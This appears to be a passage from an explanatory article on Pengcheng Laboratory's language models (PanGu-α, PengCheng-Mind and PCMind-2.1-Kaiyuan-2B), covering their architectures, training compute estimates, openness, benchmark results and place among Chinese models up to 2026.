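| Whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI, three options) | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Whether keywords fit a paper's abstract (CSL, two options) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 55.7 |

CPM's WebQA score here comes from Gao's slides. The technical report gave it only 4%, which made PanGu-α's lead look twice as large.

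PanGu-α did best on tasks where it had to write an answer. Its smaller version is the same size as CPM, so Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between them mainly to PanGu-α's larger and more varied training data, which is plausible. On classification, PanGu-α was no better than CPM and sometimes worse. Some of its wins mean little, such as a score of 52% on two-option questions, which is barely above guessing. The 13-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one by about three points on average but did slightly worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

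The largest model is missing from these tests because, according to the laboratory's introduction, its files took up terabytes, it needed 64 chips just to answer questions, and the team was still working on the evaluation. The published evidence for its abilities is therefore the perplexity score and a set of sample texts. Zeng and colleagues judged about 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but describe no formal procedure for judging them. They acknowledged that its longer answers contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. For example, when asked how clever cats can be, the model mentioned cats that had had facial cosmetic surgery and cats that liked fishing.

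Other models soon overtook the 13-billion-parameter version. Ren and colleagues later reported that it averaged 48.6 on 16 Chinese datasets with no examples in the prompt, compared with 60.7 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Baidu released that 260-billion-parameter model in December 2021 with computing support from the laboratory.

### How much training the largest model got

Zeng and colleagues called the PanGu-α models "under-trained", because their errors were still falling when training ended. Ding and Xiao give a figure for the largest: the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, about a sixth of the 250 billion in the corpus. A common rule converts this into the total number of arithmetic operations:

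training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as many again, which makes six. For PanGu-α the result is

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10²² operations.

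Ding and Xiao's own estimates are a little higher, at 5.8 × 10²² in one place and the equivalent of 6.9 × 10²² in another. GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but by these estimates it was trained with only 16 to 22% as much compute.

The technical report's training settings suggest a much longer run. They list 260,000 steps, the first half with 2,048 sequences per step and the second half with 1,024, after the team moved half the chips to other experiments. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that comes to about 409 billion tokens, which would have taken more compute than GPT-3. The team may have planned this run without finishing it, but 40 billion tokens would have kept 2,048 chips busy for only two to four days at 30–50% of peak speed, the range Epoch AI considers typical. Either the chips ran well below that speed or the run was longer than Ding and Xiao believed.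 Their count is the only one that a source states outright, but the true figure could be several times higher.

### Open release and the later Pangu models

The laboratory published the code and the parameters of the two smaller models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It later added a 350-million-parameter model and a multilingual one. It also released versions for PyTorch and for ordinary processors, so people without Ascend chips could run PanGu-α.

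The original download page has no link for the largest model, and a later list from Pengcheng Laboratory still marks it "coming soon". Without the model's files, nobody outside the project could check how good it was. However, Gao's slides describe the code, model and training text as fully open, and *Pengcheng-PanGu* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) calls the model the first fully open-source Chinese model with 200 billion parameters.

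Huawei built on PanGu-α with PanGu-Σ, a March 2023 model whose authors all worked at the company. PanGu-Σ has 1.085 trillion parameters, most of them in "experts", blocks of which only a few are active for any one token. Each expert started as a copy of a feed-forward block from PanGu-α's 13-billion-parameter model. Huawei then trained the full model on 329 billion tokens in about 100 days, using only 512 Ascend chips. PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6 on the 16 datasets where PanGu-α had scored 48.6.

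After that, the connection is mainly the name. Pangu became a Huawei brand that also covers weather forecasting and financial services, and had reached version 5.0 by June 2024, according to *Huawei PanGu*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Epoch AI estimates that Pangu Ultra, a later language model in the line, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 200 times the lower estimate for PanGu-α.

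## PengCheng-Mind and the models that followed

PengCheng-Mind (鹏城·脑海, or Pengcheng Naohai) is the successor to PanGu-α. Pengcheng Laboratory announced it in 2023, in versions with 7 billion and 201 billion parameters, and usually calls the larger one 200B. The exact release date is uncertain. In an early description, the laboratory reported training on 1 trillion tokens so far. In a later one, it reported 1.5 trillion and announced the formal release of an "advanced version". The ages of the files suggest that both descriptions went online in late 2023, about two months apart.

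The model concentrates on Chinese, with English and some other languages as secondary aims. It is about as large as PanGu-α but has a different shape, with 104 layers instead of 64 and a width of 12,672 instead of 16,384. The same rule of 12 × width² parameters per layer gives

12 × 104 × 12,672² ≈ 200.4 billion,

and the table for its 49,984 vocabulary entries adds another 0.6 billion. A deeper model puts each token through more rounds of processing, but those rounds have to happen one after another, which slows it down. The laboratory doesn't explain why it preferred this shape. The benefit of the longer context is more obvious: PengCheng-Mind can draw on 4,096 tokens at once, four times as many as PanGu-α.

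It also uses rotary position encoding. The comparison of queries and keys in attention contains no information about word order by itself. Many older models add a separate learned vector for each position. Rotary encoding instead takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle per position is θ, then for a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the match is

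q · R((n − m)θ) k,

where R is a rotation by the angle in brackets. Only the distance between the tokens, n − m, is left in the formula. Two words three places apart therefore have the same relative rotation at the start of a document as they do 4,000 tokens later, and the model doesn't have to learn the same relationship again for every position. Each attention unit in PengCheng-Mind has 132 numbers, or 66 pairs. The pairs turn at different speeds, so some register small differences in distance and others large ones.

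### What the laboratory opened

The laboratory said it aimed to open the whole training process and make the model a "seed application" that would draw companies and universities onto China Computing Net. The public repository contains the code for training and running both versions, the tokenizer, and tools for preparing data. Pengcheng Laboratory also describes two forms of the large model's weights, the files that hold its parameters. One is a set of 16 files for running the model, and the other is a much larger set that includes the optimizer's records, for further training.

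The model was only partly open. Users had to fill in an application form to try the advanced version, and the file list includes a script for processing their own text but not the laboratory's training text. The main page has no licence statement, whereas PanGu-α's smaller models came with an Apache 2.0 licence.

Running the 200B version takes 16 Ascend 910 chips, a quarter as many as the largest PanGu-α needed. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 25 GB of each chip's 32 GB of memory. Further training takes 144 chips, which few groups outside a national computing centre would have had. The 7-billion-parameter version runs on one chip, which made it a far more realistic choice for most researchers.

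The repository lists no users of the model and no benchmark scores from either the laboratory or outside testers. PengCheng-Mind was probably much better than PanGu-α, but this is inferred from its much longer training, not from test results.

The developers say they did their best to ensure that the training data complied with the rules, but that the complexity of the model and data could still cause unforeseen problems. They accept no responsibility for data security problems, "public opinion risks", or harm from people misleading or misusing the model. The disclaimer limits the laboratory's liability, but the developers don't say in it which risks they tested for.

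### 3,456 chips and 1.5 trillion tokens

The training settings that Pengcheng Laboratory published list 48 copies of the model training side by side. Each copy has its layers spread over 18 pipeline stages, with the tables in each layer cut into four slices:

48 copies × 4 slices × 18 stages = 3,456 chips.

The laboratory saved the model in the same number of pieces during training, so the figure is fairly reliable. It is 84% of the 4,096 chips in Cloud Brain II.

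One copy of the model occupies 72 chips, so each chip holds about 2.8 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, these would take 45 GB, more memory than an Ascend 910 has. The laboratory therefore divided the optimizer state among 16 copies, which reduces the total to about 13 GB per chip by the accounting used for PanGu-α.

The usual compute rule gives

6 × 201 billion × 1.5 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

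about 36 times the lower estimate for PanGu-α and more than five times the figure for GPT-3. The laboratory had fixed PanGu-α's worst weakness, its short training run, but only in part. PengCheng-Mind got about 7.5 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model in 2022 had suggested that about 20 was the most efficient ratio, which for a model this size would mean 4 trillion tokens. By the same rule, the laboratory could have spent its compute better on a model of about 120 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, which would also have been cheaper to run.

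The laboratory doesn't give a training time, but one can be estimated from the chips' speed. At 256 trillion operations a second each, 3,456 chips have a peak speed of about 885 PFLOPS. Training would take 79 days at 30% of that speed and 47 days at 50%, not counting breakdowns. The lower speed seems more likely. Each update used 3,072 sequences, or 64 per copy of the model. If these went through the 18 stages one at a time, the later stages would have to wait for the first sequences to arrive, and the earlier stages would have to wait for gradients to come back. This alone would waste about a fifth of the chips' time.

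### PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B

In December 2025 the laboratory and Tsinghua University released a model a hundredth of the size. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model meant to help groups with limited computing power. Tsinghua seems to have led the work, since seven of the twelve authors are at Tsinghua alone and three are at the laboratory alone. The corresponding author, Wenguang Chen, belongs to both, and the remaining author works for a Beijing company. The team trained the model on "Ascend 910A clusters", which probably means Cloud Brain II, though the report doesn't name the machine.

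"Kaiyuan" (开元) sounds the same as the Chinese for "open source", and the team released the model's weights, its training data and the code for both data preparation and training. According to thu-pacman's *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B*, the Tsinghua group's page for the model, all of it is under Apache 2.0, with copyright shared by the university and the laboratory. Luo and colleagues also list the licence of every source dataset, and they left out Nvidia's Nemotron data because its terms forbid redistribution. A few of the sources they used have no specified licence, so the legal position isn't quite as clear as they suggest.

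The model trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, more than PengCheng-Mind did. This is about 1,100 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio, but developers often accept the extra training compute because a small model takes little compute to run afterwards. Training still took only about 2.7 × 10²² operations, or 1.5% of what PengCheng-Mind took.

#### Choosing, repeating and ordering the data

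Public datasets often come with a quality score for each document, but the scoring methods differ, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable. To compare the data itself, Luo and colleagues sorted each dataset by its own score, took slices at several levels of quality, and trained a small model of about half a billion parameters on roughly 8 billion tokens from each slice. The small models' benchmark results showed what each slice was good for. Testing five slices of DCLM-Baseline, a large English web dataset, took less than 0.6% of the full training budget.

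FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was better for academic knowledge, while DCLM-Baseline was slightly better for everyday common sense. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, all of FineWeb-Edu was about as useful as the best 30% of DCLM-Baseline. The team therefore used all of FineWeb-Edu and the top third of DCLM-Baseline in the second of the model's five training phases. Data with higher quality scores didn't always improve results, and sometimes worsened them on two common-sense tests. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they used these comparisons coarsely, and people still chose the final mixture by judgement.

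Because good text is scarce, the team repeated the best of it. The model trained on all of FineWeb-Edu in phase 2, then on roughly the best 50%, 30% and 10% in the next three phases, so it trained on the top tenth four times and the bottom half once. Before the main run, the team tested repetition on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 30 billion training tokens each time. Training on the best third of the data three times gave an average score of 50.8, against 50.6 for training on everything once. Training on only the best 14% about seven times raised the MMLU score by two points but lowered the average to 48.9. The experiment is better evidence against heavy repetition than for mild repetition, because the small gain from mild repetition could easily be noise.

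In the last three phases the model also read each dataset from worst to best. The difficulty was to do this without bunching up whole datasets, since they differ in size and scoring. The team ranked the documents within each dataset and rescaled the ranks:

place in the queue = rank × (documents in all datasets ÷ documents in this dataset).

Suppose one dataset has 100 documents and another has 1,000. The 50th document of the first and the 500th of the second both get the value 550, so they are next to each other in the middle of the queue. Quality therefore rises steadily while the mix of subjects stays the same.

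Saving the best text for last would normally give it the least effect, because developers shrink each update towards zero near the end of training. Luo and colleagues shrank the updates only moderately and averaged the last eight saved copies of the model to smooth out the remaining fluctuations. In a small trial, a version of this method scored 51.0, another small gain over the 50.6 for random order.

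#### Stable training on old chips

The 910A supports only FP16 for fast 16-bit arithmetic, which can't represent a number above 65,504. Newer chips also have a 16-bit format with a much wider range. In the team's tests with a standard design, some internal values grew past 10,000 after a trillion tokens. Small gradients were also a problem, because FP16 can round them to zero. Training software prevents this by multiplying the gradients by a large factor, but it lowers that factor when large values are close to overflowing. The small gradients are then rounded to zero, and the model stops learning properly.

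The team limited the large values in several ways. "Soft-capping" replaces each raw output score x with

30 × tanh(x / 30),

which barely changes small scores but never goes beyond 30 in either direction. A score of 10 becomes about 9.6, and a score of 1,000 becomes 30. "Sandwich normalization" rescales what each part of a layer produces before adding it to the running total, so the total can't grow out of control as it moves up through the layers. The team also rescaled the queries and keys in attention, and kept a few sensitive calculations in 32 bits. These methods already existed, and Google's Gemma 2 used some of them. The contribution of Kaiyuan-2B is a complete public example of a 2.2-trillion-token run on chips that date from 2019.

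#### Scores against similar models

The team tested Kaiyuan-2B on 15 benchmarks. The table gives the average and four of the individual scores, in percent. All the models except Alibaba's Qwen3 have public training data.

| Model | Average of 15 | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Chinese exams (C-Eval) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyuan-2B | 59.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
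| OLMo-2 1B | 48.6 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 30.5 | 44.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 51.9 | 31.1 | 22.6 | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| YuLan-Mini 2.4B | 61.7 | 66.7 | 61.6 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 39.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.4 | 75.4 | 52.4 | 66.7 | 65.4 |

Kaiyuan-2B scores clearly higher than the two smaller open models. Most of its lead over SmolLM2 comes from Chinese, maths and code, which the team prioritised; on the nine English tests of knowledge and reasoning, the gap is only 1.7 points. YuLan-Mini is somewhat larger and scores higher, though it was trained on only about half as many tokens. Qwen3 is slightly smaller and nine points ahead, but Alibaba trained it on far more data, up to 36 trillion tokens.

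The team ran these tests itself, and the training data include a small amount of material from MMLU, GSM8K and four other benchmarks, which the model was trained on ten times in phase 4 and thirty times in phase 5. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether this material came only from questions set aside for training. If it included test questions, six of the 15 scores would be unreliable. Kaiyuan-2B has the highest score in the comparison on one of the six, WinoGrande, ahead even of a Qwen model twice its size. But it has one of the lowest scores on another, HellaSwag, which is hard to reconcile with memorised answers. Without those six, its lead over SmolLM2 grows from about seven points to nine, so the overall ranking doesn't depend on them.

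Kaiyuan-2B is a base model, meaning that it continues text but has not been trained for conversation. The Tsinghua group advises users to put examples in the prompt or train the model further for a particular task. An undated copy of the model's page shows 1,572 downloads in a month.

### Other groups and Cloud Brain II

Other developers also used the laboratory's machine. The best-known case is Baidu, which used it for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Gao also lists several specialised models from the Cloud Brain programme: Dasheng for images, Changxi for mixed media, Tongyan for many languages and Tongtu for networks of linked data.

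Official claims go much further. Xiong (2026), in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, a Shenzhen newspaper report on the national prize, writes that the Cloud Brain project supported the training and use of more than half of China's domestic large models, including iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian. The prize covered a whole system of hardware and software and its adoption by industry, and Xiong also credits the project with guiding 25 computing centres and prompting companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile to build more than ten clusters of 10,000 Ascend chips. "Support" could therefore mean little more than using a similar design or the same software, and those models were not necessarily trained on Cloud Brain II.

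### Standing among the models of 2026

Kaiyuan-2B appears to be the laboratory's latest language model. 睿思网 reported in October 2026 that Cloud Brain III, which had just entered trial operation, would support the training of Chinese large models, but named none.

Other Chinese developers have since moved far ahead. 央视新闻's *AI“大脑”上新！国产人工智能开启实用“能办事”时代* (2026), a state television report from July, describes Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters and overall ability close to that of the best closed models. In its own comparison, *MiniCPM5 1B* ranks its model as the best open one of about a billion parameters, with its clearest advantages in tool use, coding and hard reasoning. Unlike Kaiyuan-2B, the model also had extensive further training after the base stage, so it is the more practical choice for an assistant.

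The fairest comparison is with other models trained on Huawei's chips. In the same month as Kaiyuan-2B, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) presented a series of models from the state-owned operator China Telecom, with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, all trained on Ascend. Huawei followed with openPangu-2.0-Pro in July 2026. According to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), it has 505 billion parameters, uses 18 billion of them per token, and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens. By the compute rule, counting only the active parameters, its training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, only twice the figure for PengCheng-Mind. Because PengCheng-Mind uses all 201 billion of its parameters for every token, the laboratory could train it on less than a twentieth as much text.

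China Telecom's next series has the best results of the group in outside tests. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the model, Xing4.1-Preview, tied for third place in the November 2026 agent rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, 0.4 points behind the leader. It also came third in coding. China Telecom trained it with MindSpore, which the laboratory had also used for PengCheng-Mind.
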